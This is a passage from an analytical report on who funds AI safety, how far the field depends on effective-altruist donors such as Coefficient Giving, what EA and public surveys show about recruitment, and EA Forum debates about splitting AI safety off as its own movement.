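In 2023 the British government promised £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Public funding is usually mixed with private money. The institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for outside researchers, also has money from AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and nobody has published how much each gave. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the US National Science Foundation's first AI safety programme, which ran in 2023 and 2024. AI Forge, a newer American programme, funds university research on interpretability and control through one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

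Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is the clearest example of a private donor with no EA background. It gave $10 million to 27 projects in 2025, and nearly all of its AI safety work is academic. One $500,000 award went to three researchers at Ohio State University, according to the university's *Event Recap*.

The largest gap in the record is companies' spending on their own safety teams. Companies don't publish it, and there is no agreed line between safety research and ordinary product work. MacAskill reported that some employers pay a starting technical safety researcher roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, a thousand such researchers would cost as much as everything Coefficient plans to commit in 2026, though actual spending could be well above or below that. If philanthropy shrank, companies could keep many researchers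 employed, but only those they wanted, working on questions they allowed.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may soon be the second-largest donor. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. By November it had still not published a list of recipients, so Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the year is a guess. The foundation's independence from the company is also debatable, because its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

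So far, recorded gifts from people who have worked at AI companies are small. The list in Epoch AI's *Support Us* includes $100,000 from Girish Sastry and $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, both formerly of OpenAI. Much larger sums may follow, since Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, although the pledges are not legally binding. If the money arrives, it will make AI safety less dependent on Moskovitz, but it would do less to make the field independent of EA, because some of these donors have long-standing EA ties.

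The older American foundations have taken more interest in AI as a social issue than in catastrophic risk. The Packard Foundation has made two grants worth $450,000 in all for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries, according to its page on the *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Cummings (2026), writing for a company that helps people find grants, reports in *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet* that Packard, Ford, MacArthur and seven others have pooled $500 million over five years. The coalition's theme is AI in the public interest, so only part of this money would count as AI safety on most definitions.

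Publicity has brought in few large new donors. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for a long time.

### Totals and the largest share

Manifund's estimates for 13 funders add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. There is no comparable table for 2024, but there are known or approximate figures for Coefficient, the SFF, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund.

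| Year | Coefficient | Other funders counted | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | about $77 million, from three funders | 69% |
| 2025 | $409 million | about $157 million, from seven funders | 72% |
| 2026 (expected) | about $1 billion | about $852 million, from twelve funders | 54% |

The small rise in Coefficient's share between 2024 and 2025 probably isn't meaningful, because Manifund's $409 million for 2025 includes a fund for other global catastrophic risks. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million gives 69%, the same as in 2024. An independent guess in a December 2024 forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, is roughly consistent with that share. It estimated that groups Coefficient would not fund could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money.

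The fall in Coefficient's share to 54% in 2026 depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, without which the share would be 62%. Even the 62% is uncertain, because the figures for Longview and Macroscopic are targets, and Longview has taken down the page that stated its own. But the July bulletin reported that Longview's running total had risen by $177 million in about six months, so its target may prove too low.

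One of Coefficient Giving's own estimates doesn't fit these totals. It put climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9–15 billion, at about 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies an AI total of $450–750 million, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22–37%. The estimate is rough and may cover a wider range of work, whereas the table counts only funders with figures of their own. But if it is even roughly right, the table omits a good deal of money, and Coefficient's share is smaller than the table implies.

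Manifund also runs Trace, a database that listed $3.5 billion in AI safety grants by November 2026. Its coverage is uneven too. Manifund uses its best guesses for funders that don't report, and it can itemise only 9% of the $47 million it attributes to AISTOF. The total was $2.8 billion when Manifund published *Announcing Trace* in August, and some of the increase will be older grants that its staff have found since.

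### Who counts as an EA donor

In the table below, "EA-linked" covers donors who choose causes using EA's method and funds that developed in EA circles, including Longview and Macroscopic. The middle row covers donors who share the concern about AI but don't clearly identify with EA. Moskovitz's gifts through the SFF and Lightcone Commons count as EA-linked, and the rest of those two rounds goes in the middle row.

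| Donors | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| EA-linked: Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, EA Funds, BlueDot Impact, Moskovitz's other gifts | $500 million (88%) | $1,349 million (73%) |
| Shared concern: Tallinn, Astralis, AISTOF, donors on Manifund, smaller funds | $56 million (10%) | $233 million (13%) |
| No tie: Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI Foundation | $10 million (2%) | $270 million (15%) |

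The border between the top two rows is disputed partly because hardly any donor formally declares an affiliation. Tallinn, who was funding AI safety before EA had a name, is the usual example. Yáñez-Richards, reporting for the Spanish news agency EFE in September 2026, named him beside Moskovitz as a patron of effective altruism. But his priorities include speed limits on AI development, off-switches and committees that can veto development, and a person can support all of these without accepting EA's views on malaria nets or expected value. Donors also now have a political reason to avoid the EA label, while critics who allege a coordinated EA network have a reason to apply it widely.

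The classification of Tallinn's money barely affects the totals. Moving all his known gifts into the top row raises the EA-linked share for 2026 from 73% to 75%. The classification of Moskovitz's money matters much more. If Coefficient were counted as a philanthropic organisation that merely shares EA's criteria, the EA-linked share would drop to 17%. Counting only EA Funds, the one grantmaker with EA in its name, would reduce it to about 0.2%. Coefficient fits better in the top row because it still applies EA's criteria and pays for EA events.

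### Ten organisations and their first money

The ten organisations below are prominent and have public records of their early funding. This selection favours organisations that large donors have supported. The details come mainly from Coefficient Giving's account of its early grants, Epoch AI's list of donors, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which lists some of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2022.

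| Organisation | Who started it | First or early grant | Main funding since |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins, 2000 | The Atkinses' own money | Thiel, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, cryptocurrency donors |
| Future of Life Institute | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others, 2014 | $10 million from Elon Musk, 2015 | Buterin's 2021 gift |
| MATS, a research training programme | Students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | $250,000 from Open Philanthropy, 2019 | Open Philanthropy and others |
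| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Jason Matheny, 2019 | $55 million from Open Philanthropy | Mainly Open Philanthropy; it now makes grants itself |
| Redwood Research | Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito, 2021 | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Coefficient, over $70 million for two years |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, 2022 | $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy, 2022 | Open Philanthropy and others |
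| Epoch AI | Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, 2022 | Coefficient, $68 million for three years |
| FAR.AI, a research institute | Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins, 2022 | $460,000 from Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Coefficient, $28.7 million for three years |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government, 2023 | £100 million of public money | Government |
| Resolution | Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | $160 million from Coefficient | Coefficient |

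Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, gave a first or early grant to seven of the ten organisations. Two of the exceptions, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, began before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and the third is a government body. Every private organisation on the list founded since 2016 received such a grant. Because of how the sample was chosen, this doesn't show that every new group needed the money, but it is what one would expect if EA's donors nearly created the profession.

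The founders' backgrounds are more varied than their initial funding sources. Tegmark is a physicist, Matheny had directed a research agency for US intelligence, and Gleave and Hendrycks came from machine learning at Berkeley. Irving had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British institute. Some also had EA connections, but nobody records founders' loyalties, so the founding record is weaker evidence than the grants.

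FAR.AI shows that a list of supporters can mislead. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) named five principal backers, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the SFF. But a Coefficient grant entry copied by the Longterm Wiki (2026) records $28.675 million from Coefficient, which would be about 95% of $30 million. Open Philanthropy created one of the other four backers, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

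Small donors still matter when an organisation is starting. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* traces part of Resolution back to $143,000 that four people with individual grant budgets gave in August 2023 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged into Resolution. When EA Funds launched its new fund, it similarly argued that large donors can only back organisations that somebody has already helped through their first months.

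Coefficient is now trying to take on more of that early work. Project Tailwind, which it launched in September 2026, offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and its staff especially hope to attract people who work at the leading AI companies. A researcher with no EA background might leave such a company and start an organisation with EA-linked money. That organisation would look independent of EA if judged by its founder, but not if judged by its funding.

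### What a grant can and cannot prove

A large grant shows that an organisation depends on a donor for its budget, but not that the donor decides its conclusions. Berger warned his own staff against the "trap" of fitting grantees into the funder's vision "almost like subcontractors", which suggests that the danger is real. Coefficient's grantmakers press organisations to grow, buy more computing power and pay higher salaries. A group that agrees may keep its opinions but become too large for any other donor to support if Coefficient stops funding it.

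A funder's refusals are better evidence of its power. The December 2024 post listed work that Open Philanthropy would not support, including political campaigns and most "agent foundations" work (mathematical research on how ideal agents would reason). It estimated that groups doing such work had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF's latest round.

Donors can also withdraw funding over what a recipient says. In October 2026 Tallinn's fund cancelled a recommended grant to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, because of public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The fund didn't allege any fault in his research.

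By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures give any shares they acquire in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they don't profit from the policies they support. This limits conflicts of interest but doesn't make grantees less dependent on Coefficient's funding.

### If Coefficient stopped

One test of how far AI safety depends on EA-linked money is to calculate what would happen to its funding if Coefficient made no new grants and nobody else gave more to compensate. The calculation leaves out company safety teams and government institutes because neither has a usable annual total.

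| Scenario | Budget counted | What would remain | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: Coefficient stops | $566 million | $157 million | 28% |
| 2026: Coefficient stops | $1,852 million | $852 million | 46% |
| 2026: Moskovitz's gifts through the SFF and Lightcone Commons stop too | $1,852 million | $818 million | 44% |
| 2026: as above, leaving the OpenAI Foundation out of the count | $1,602 million | $568 million | 35% |
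| 2026: as above, and all other EA-linked donors stop | $1,602 million | $253 million | 16% |

The 35% figure is the most useful, because estimates of the OpenAI Foundation's grants are partly guesswork and the foundation is tied to a company. On that basis, AI safety would fail the strict test of continuing at about its present size, but it would not vanish. The remaining $568 million is almost exactly what all funders, including Coefficient, gave in 2025, so losing nearly two-thirds of its funding would set the field back about one year.

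That comparison is only as reliable as the 2026 plans. If Longview and Macroscopic met half their targets, the 35% share would fall to 29%. An extra $200 million a year in government spending, a figure assumed only for illustration, would instead raise the 35% to about 43%.

Closures would come in stages. Redwood, Epoch AI, FAR.AI and Resolution have multi-year or very large grants, so they could keep working for a while before they had to shrink. Epoch AI, for example, might eventually shrink a great deal, because Coefficient's renewal is worth about $23 million a year, while the other gifts with stated amounts on Epoch's public list total roughly $2 million since 2023. Epoch also does consulting, which might sustain a smaller organisation.

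The loss would affect training programmes and people on short grants first. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and has made about 1,300 small grants, has raised $71 million, at least $25.6 million of it from Coefficient. In September 2026 Coefficient also handed BlueDot its funding for people changing careers, with a grant to pay for it, so two apparently separate sources of support for newcomers depend on one donor. University groups would also be vulnerable, because EA-linked donors such as Open Philanthropy have probably funded most of those that work on AI safety, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

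MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, the British institute and the companies' teams would have the smallest direct losses, along with the political and theoretical groups that Coefficient already declines to fund. But those groups would face hundreds of new competitors for the remaining money, and in the SFF's rounds they might well lose to organisations with longer records.

The loss of staff could slow any recovery. Manifund counts about 140 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety grants at the 13 funders, 75 of them at Coefficient. A new donor with $500 million would need people to find and check recipients, and Coefficient says its giving is already limited more by a lack of staff than by a lack of money.

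Tuna and Moskovitz are unlikely to stop funding AI safety suddenly, since they have promised to give away the great majority of their wealth within their lifetimes and their AI grants are rising. It is easier to imagine them moving money to other causes. EA Funds noted that Coefficient had raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, calling this a one-off surge. A donor able to add $825 million to one cause in a year could cut a similar sum from another, and the usual EA reason would be that the second cause was no longer neglected.

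## Surveys of people in the field and of the public

Grant records show who funds AI safety but are poor evidence of who joins it. The longest-running survey of the people involved covers EAs. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on several EA causes, ran the survey's latest round in 2024, with 2,078 respondents. No one has run a comparable survey of people who work in AI safety, with the same questions year after year, so the evidence about how they entered the field comes mostly from EA sources.

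### Who fills in the EA Survey

Rethink Priorities can't draw a random sample of effective altruists because nobody knows how many there are. Instead, people choose to take part after seeing a link. In 2024, 29.4% of respondents came from a direct email, 18.5% from 80,000 Hours and 14.6% from the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The number of respondents therefore varies a great deal. The question about gender, which has a count for every round, was answered by 863 people in 2014, 2,651 in 2018, 1,621 in 2020, 3,245 in 2022 and 1,916 in 2024. EA shrinking after the collapse of FTX may explain part of the 41% fall after 2022, but the 2024 figure is higher than the one for 2020, when EA was still growing.

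Rethink Priorities can also track individuals who logged in or left an email address. Of roughly 3,200 such people in 2022, about 77% did not reappear in 2024. Some will have left EA, while others skipped the survey or gave a different address, and the data don't show which. A researcher who moved into AI safety and stopped calling herself an EA would be counted with people who were too busy to respond.

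### How people find EA

The survey includes a question about where respondents first heard of EA, with one answer allowed. The table compares the 2024 answers with those in *EA Survey 2022*.

| Where respondents first heard of EA | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Book, article or blog post | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 4.4% | 8.4% |

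In 2014 and 2015, 3–5% of respondents had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours, compared with 24.6% of those who joined most recently. Some of the increase comes from 80,000 Hours advertising the survey to its own readers. Excluding the respondents it referred lowers its 2024 share from 15.8% to 11.5%, but the same correction lowers its 2020 share to about 8%, so the rise is probably real.

80,000 Hours, the largest organisational route into EA, now concentrates on AI, so it is also a route into AI safety. A student who finds the site while looking for career advice might take up both, or might get a job in AI safety and ignore EA. The student would be likely to answer a survey of EAs only in the first case.

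LessWrong, by contrast, has become a less common route into EA. In 2014, 39.1% of respondents had first heard of EA there, but by 2024 the figure was below 10%. Meanwhile, LessWrong users were writing more about AI. *Estimating EA growth rates* (2023), which a staff member of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) compiled from 14 projects, reports that the number of well-received LessWrong posts tagged "AI" rose by 143% in 2022 and by a projected 102% in 2023, or nearly fivefold in two years. If LessWrong was sending more people into AI safety while accounting for a smaller share of people entering EA, the rationalist route into AI safety may be more independent of EA than it was in 2014. However, the number of posts doesn't measure how many people entered AI safety, and a few prolific writers could account for much of the growth.

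### Is EA's share of newcomers falling?

None of these figures gives the share of AI safety's newcomers who arrive through EA. The EA Survey provides some information on how many arrive that way, without measuring the total number of newcomers.

Stephen McAleese, who has also tracked the field's funding, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work, compared with his estimate of about 400 in total for 2022. He mainly listed organisations and estimated the staff of each, so he could easily have missed people working outside them.

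On those figures the field gained about 700 people in three years, or a little over 230 a year. EA is large enough to have supplied all of them. In 2025, CEA counted about 4,900 people who were starting to take substantial action on EA principles, about 1,000 more than the year before, judging mainly by attendance at its selective conferences. The AI safety field's growth therefore doesn't show whether most of its recruits still come from EA or hardly any do.

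Training programmes like MATS and BlueDot Impact are a better source, because people apply to them as they enter the field. But application forms usually ask how the applicant heard about the programme, which records only the last step. Someone who joined an EA group as a student and later saw MATS mentioned on LessWrong might well answer "LessWrong". Both programmes also have EA-linked funding, so their intake probably overstates EA's share of the whole field. It also leaves out people who enter by other routes, such as engineers who move to a safety team within the same company.

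Surveys can also make it hard to distinguish people who came through EA and dropped the name from people who never had any contact with it. Suppose EA brings in 60 of every 100 newcomers to AI safety, and 50 of those 60 call themselves EAs. A few years later, EA still brings in 60 of every 100, but only 20 of them use the name. A survey that asked each group of newcomers whether they were EAs would show the share falling from 50% to 20%, although EA's part in recruiting them had not changed.

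Surveys can also overstate EA's influence. A computer scientist who learned about AI risk from the news and found a job through 80,000 Hours could count as an EA recruit on a question about how people entered the field, but he might have found a similar job without it. A useful survey would ask where people first met the idea that AI could be catastrophic, whether they had ever used an EA group, event, grant or adviser, and what they call themselves now.

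People under pressure also may not answer the last question frankly. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked EAs to rate how comfortable they felt telling others about their involvement, and only 53% chose an answer above the midpoint of the five-point scale. These people were willing to fill in an EA survey, and they answered before the political attacks of 2026. Former EAs working in policy have more to lose from the association and would presumably be less comfortable.

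The share of newcomers who arrive through EA has probably fallen since 2022, because AI safety has become better known and LessWrong, universities and companies offer other routes into the field. This is an inference from the growth of those alternatives, and nobody has measured the decline.

### EAs who care most about AI

The 2024 survey is more useful for testing whether AI safety is drawing people away from EA. If this were spillout in Hadden and Tarrow's sense, the people most concerned about AI would be leaving EA for AI safety. If many had left, the remaining EAs would probably be less concerned about AI than before.

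About 1,850 respondents rated causes on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. AI risk drew level with global health and poverty at the top. About 70% of respondents rated each of them a top or near-top priority, and 35% rated AI risk the top priority, compared with 30% for global health. Only AI risk and animal welfare had higher ratings than in 2022.

Respondents who gave AI a high priority were also more satisfied with the EA community than those who gave it a low one, and about as likely as other respondents to expect to be involved in three years. So among people still in EA, there is no sign that those most interested in AI are preparing to leave.

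The survey misses people who have already left EA, so AI's rating could have risen because people who cared more about other causes left. In that case EA would be turning into an AI safety community with some global health work, and the two movements would be merging. The survey can't rule this out, but support for animal welfare also rose, which is evidence against the simplest version, in which everyone not working on AI loses interest.

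When asked to divide EA's resources by percentage, respondents gave an average of about 37% to present-day human causes, 35% to longtermist causes (a category that included global catastrophic risks) and 24% to animals. More engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to present-day human ones, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8% respectively. EA's most active members therefore have priorities closer to AI safety than its casual supporters do.

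Rethink Priorities also asked whether effects on the very long-term future were the most important consideration in doing good. The average response was neutral, with respondents divided into two camps, and agreement had fallen slightly since 2022 while concern about AI rose. Some EAs may now think AI is dangerous enough within their own lifetimes to be a priority without longtermism. But concern about AI is still far from independent of longtermism, since people who agreed with the statement gave AI higher ratings.

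People who joined for the causes are the most likely to leave if a community for their cause appears elsewhere. In one round of the *EA Survey*, respondents said whether they would have got involved if EA had not worked much on the causes that interested them most at the time. A majority (57.2%) thought it at least probable, but 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not have joined. Motives are hard to recall, and people who have stayed in EA have a reason to remember being drawn by its principles, so the true proportion who came for a cause may be higher than a third.

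EAs also had reasons to leave that were unrelated to AI safety. In Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, 46% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that they wanted EA to change more than it had after FTX collapsed, and 26% disagreed. 41% agreed that EA had "a vacuum of leadership", and 22% disagreed. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower than in December 2022, just after the collapse.

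### EA's numbers since 2022

EA's attendance and pledges fell until 2023 or 2024 and then recovered. If AI safety were drawing support away from EA, they should have kept falling as AI safety grew.

Applications to EA Global, EA's main conference series, fell 42% between 2022 and 2024. CEA reported that attendance rose 28% in 2025. According to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), the London conference that year had 1,596 people, the most at any EA Global so far.

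Pledges have followed a similar path. New lifetime 10% pledges to Giving What We Can (GWWC) grew by 24% in 2025, according to *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation*, and Klijnstra (2026) puts the number of new pledges that year at 1,080. An earlier GWWC evaluation gives approximate numbers for 2023 and 2024. *Estimating EA growth rates* projected that new pledges would fall by 44% in 2023, which implies roughly 1,070 in 2022.

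| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants to EA Global | 5,988 | – | 3,460 | – |
| People attending EA Global | – | – | 2,294 | 2,943 |
| New 10% pledges | about 1,070 (implied) | about 600 | about 900 | 1,080 |
| Monthly users of the EA Forum, in November | 5,509 | – | 3,561 | – |

If the projection was right, new pledges were back to about their 2022 level by 2025. Conference applications may not have recovered, because even a 28% rise in 2025, matching the rise in attendance, would have left them about a quarter below 2022.

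Comparisons with earlier attendance are unreliable because the counting method has varied. CEA (2023) reported 2,695 EA Global attendees by the middle of 2023. That is more than in the whole of 2024, but the 2024 figure counts each person once even if they attended several conferences, and the 2023 figure may not.

The number of people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge passed 10,000 in August 2025, according to the organisation's *August News* (2025). A running total like this can hardly fall, so it would keep rising even if a fair number of people dropped away. In its 2025 evaluation, the organisation found that people were abandoning their pledges faster than it had previously estimated, although those who stayed gave more over time. It also calculated that the rate of new pledges was about 40% lower in 2023–24 than in 2020–22, which it attributed partly to slower growth in EA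 and to its own late shift towards seeking pledges.

CEA's wider figures also point to a recovery. CEA divides people into tiers, from those who have just looked into EA to those committing themselves to it. It set growth targets of 7.5–10% for three of these tiers in 2025, and the number of people in each grew by about 25%. Comparable spending rose by only 0.4%, so the growth didn't come simply from spending more.

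CEA was measuring its own programmes, however, and their growth was uneven. Attendance at virtual events more than doubled, while the number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by 1%. The number of forum users who read at least 20 posts and wrote something fell from 1,809 to 1,798. Online introductions are easy to expand, and people who attend one may never come back.

MacAskill has observed that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on campuses. Among groups in CEA's two support programmes, however, the number of people completing an introductory course rose from about 760 in 2024 to about 935 in 2025, so EA student groups are evidently not disappearing where CEA supports them. There is no matching count for groups it doesn't support, which are presumably the ones most at risk of displacement.

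The average age of EA survey respondents also rose, from 27.4 in 2014 to 32.4 in 2024. Recent joiners were about 28 when they first got involved, compared with about 25 in the earliest cohorts. Students made up a smaller share of respondents in 2024 than in 2022. That could mean that undergraduates who would once have joined EA now go straight to AI safety groups, but EA's move towards mid-career professionals would produce the same pattern.

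The timing of EA's decline and recovery is the best argument against a large spillout. EA's numbers dropped just after FTX collapsed and grew again in 2025, when Coefficient's commitments to AI safety doubled. If EA were losing many members to AI safety, it should have shrunk most when AI safety was expanding fastest. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, told AFP in November 2026 that EA was "on an up right now" after several difficult years, citing attendance at the New York conference that October. His job is to promote EA, but the figures for 2025 support his claim.

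EA could still be losing people gradually. An AI safety researcher might attend EA Global every year to recruit staff and see friends, long after she has stopped giving to EA's other causes. By Navrátil's standard she has only partly left, and CEA would count her the same as before.

### What the public knows and fears

Most people who worry about AI have never had anything to do with EA, and many have probably never heard of it. In a 2022 poll of about 6,000 American adults, Rethink Priorities estimated that between 3% and 7% had heard of EA, depending on how much respondents had to know about it to be counted. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

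The rise in concern almost certainly owes more to ChatGPT than to EA. The concern also covers much more than the AI safety movement's subject. A person who fears losing a job, or seeing faked videos of politicians, would give Pew the same answer as one who fears human extinction, so the fact that half the public is worried about AI doesn't mean that half the public would potentially support AI safety.

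Internet searches give a closer comparison because they can distinguish catastrophic risk from other worries. *Estimating EA growth rates* reports that Google searches about existential risk from advanced AI rose by 42% in 2022 and by a projected 269% in 2023. Searches for effective altruism rose by 186% and then fell by 21%. EA still had 2.3 times as many searches in 2023, but the growth rates imply that it had nearly 11 times as many in 2022.

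Part of that change was a spike in interest in EA at the end of 2022, when FTX was in the news. The EA website's home page had 90,000 views that November and 37,000 the following February. If the scandal inflated the 2022 figure, the swing towards AI was smaller than it looks. Still, Wikipedia views followed a similar pattern. Views of the articles on AI safety and existential risk from AI tripled in 2023, while views of the article on EA, the movement that had funded much of the work on that risk, fell by 27%.

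Rethink Priorities' Pulse project surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024 and about 5,600 between February and April 2025. *Wave 2 of Pulse* describes questions on awareness of EA and related people and organisations, attitudes to ten charitable causes, and concern about AI. Because the same people answered questions about EA and AI, the survey can be used to test whether those who have heard of EA are more likely to worry about AI, which separate polls cannot do.

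Even a sample of 5,600 is small for studying EA. If 2% of adults had heard of it, about 110 respondents would have, and sampling error would typically put the poll's estimate between about 1.6% and 2.4%. A modest change in awareness between two waves could easily be chance. Concern about AI is common enough for the same poll to measure changes in it well.

The EAs in Rethink Priorities' surveys are also very unlike the public. In 2024, 70% were on the political left or centre-left, 4.5% were on the right, and 68.8% were men. Of those who named a university they had attended, almost 30% named one of the world's top 25. If AI safety began to draw members from the worried half of the population, their politics and education would differ from those of EAs, and even a fairly small survey of newcomers would show this. Politics and education would be easier to measure than whether newcomers call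 themselves EAs, and newcomers would have less reason to hide them.

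## Arguments inside the two communities about separating

Since 2023, EAs and AI safety workers have argued, mostly on the EA Forum, about whether AI safety should become a separate movement. Survey data can show how many people stop calling themselves EAs, but little about what those people think they have left behind. The arguments are better evidence of this because they show which of EA's ideas the participants expect a separate movement to keep.

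The people who write these posts are more likely than others in either community to still care what happens to EA. Three of the main texts came out of the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of people who run EA organisations. One author had just filled in its survey, and the other two wrote memos for it. Someone who came to AI safety through a computer science degree has little reason to post on the EA Forum, and many people who have left EA no longer read it.

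### A movement of its own

The proposal to separate grew out of a complaint about student groups. On 3 August 2023 Dave Banerjee, who had led the EA group at Columbia University, posted *University EA groups need fixing*. He described retreats where newcomers heard unfamiliar ideas from confident people, had no time to check them, and went home believing them too strongly. He suspected that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area had a similar effect, because people who moved there suddenly began to take AI risk more seriously.

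In a comment that other users were quoting by 18 September, MacAskill replied that he had also felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups were prone to this because they can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. His best guess at a remedy was that AI safety was now large and famous enough that it "should have its own movement, separate from EA".

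He also wanted to protect EA. AI safety was "more homegrown" than EA's other causes, and he worried that it would end up "eating EA". He wanted far more resources for AI safety, but he thought the world would still need EA if AI progress slowed, if the subject stopped being neglected, or if the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong in some important way.

In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, dated 18 September, Barnes (2023) described what he hoped would follow a split. AI safety would grow among machine learning researchers, while EA would grow through its other causes and as a community interested in doing good generally. EA would then have the same relationship to AI safety as it has to global health. He called this rough speculation.

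One commenter argued that people in global health can easily work elsewhere if EA starts to feel like an AI organisation, because EA funds so little of the field. In 2021 EA spent about $400 million on global health, about 0.6% of the nearly $70 billion the world spent on development assistance for health. The commenter had met some people in global health at conferences who weren't sure EA was still for them. Nick Laing, who works in global health, asked the organisers of a conference in Boston whether it was worth attending. They estimated that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health, which he took to mean 100–150 people. He wrote that half that number would have made him doubtful about going.

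Others thought AI safety would gain from separation too. David Nash met someone at EA's 2023 London conference who hadn't known people would discuss AI safety there until somebody suggested going. He thought the field had probably missed recruits because it lacked its own identity. The philosopher Michael Plant compared EA to a university, which doesn't stop mattering when its students graduate. He thought people could learn about AI risk from EA and then leave, and new cohorts would follow.

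The main objection to separating came from people who had used EA reasoning to choose AI safety. One of them thought pushing such people out would betray EA's principles, and that EA should treat its early concern about AI as evidence that its methods work. Another feared that separate groups would reduce intellectual diversity further, since people working on different causes still met at the same conferences. A supporter of separation replied that many AI safety people would keep attending EA events. The recovery in EA Global attendance is consistent with that.

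A third group questioned whether AI safety needed a movement at all, since global health mostly does without one. The usual answer was that a malaria charity can pay people with no interest in EA to hand out bed nets, but a funder who wants to reduce AI risk needs people who will work out for themselves what to do. That described the field well when it was young, but it is less persuasive for the parts of AI safety that now have established research programmes, where a competent engineer can contribute without sharing a particular philosophy.

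### Keeping EA's ways of thinking

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert. Arden Koehler, who directs its web programme, argued in a memo that her team should still teach EA ideas and send readers to the EA community. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* recommends the memo, which guides the web team's strategy, but Koehler wasn't speaking for 80,000 Hours as a whole.

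Her first premise is that nobody yet knows how to make AI go well, so people need to keep reconsidering what they do. She points out that some dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, were recognised only recently, in reply to the objection that the field now has settled plans, at least in areas like chip regulation. Her second premise is that advanced AI will raise moral questions that common sense can't answer, such as whether AI systems should have rights. She adds that people working on AI face strong temptations from money, fashion and power, and that a community that rewards moral behaviour can help them resist. She thinks EA is the existing movement that comes closest to offering both flexibility and moral purpose.

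Koehler then compared the alternatives. Rationalists are flexible, inventive and concerned about AI, but they care more about reasoning well than about doing good. AI safety professionals outside EA and rationalist circles are good at concrete work, but she thought their wish to look normal discourages open moral argument. She also thought their focus on protecting humans makes it awkward to discuss the interests of AI systems. The School for Moral Ambition, a newer movement, shares EA's moral focus but doesn't work on AI. A movement designed for the purpose might be better than any of these, but she expected an attempt to build one to take too long and probably fail.

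Readers gave two reasons to think EAs are especially useful to AI safety. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought that, person for person, EAs were still better at founding new research agendas. Caleb Parikh, who compiled the list of thirteen "EA-adjacent" figures that MacAskill quotes, thought the great majority of people doing the best work held roughly EA values.

Critics pointed out that this argument is circular. If EAs decide which work is best, and EA organisations steer their own people into it, most of those doing the "best" work will be EAs. Someone without EA ties would have to rate the research to avoid this problem, and nobody in the discussion offered such a rating. Another critic argued that the people building AI shape it most, and that the most influential of them, Sam Altman, has publicly split with EA.

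The harshest reply was that EA's work on AI safety had become "a talent program for Anthropic". On this view, EAs talk about flexible reasoning but nearly always conclude that they should take a well-paid job at an AI company. Another commenter answered that EAs seemed to make up less than a quarter of the companies' trust and safety teams, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous projects that commenter had worked on. Both were describing people they knew. A third thought that belonging to one friendly community had made people less willing to oppose the companies at all. If that is right, AI safety could gain some independence from the industry by loosening its ties to EA.

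MacAskill made a related argument about EA's culture with a simple formula from economics. He writes the value that EA produces as

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where K is money, L is labour, and α, a number between 0 and 1, shows how much money matters relative to labour. A stands for culture, institutions and knowledge. Because A multiplies everything else, improving it by 10% raises V by 10%, and that gain grows as the movement grows. If money and labour both double, V doubles too, so the same improvement in culture is worth twice as much.

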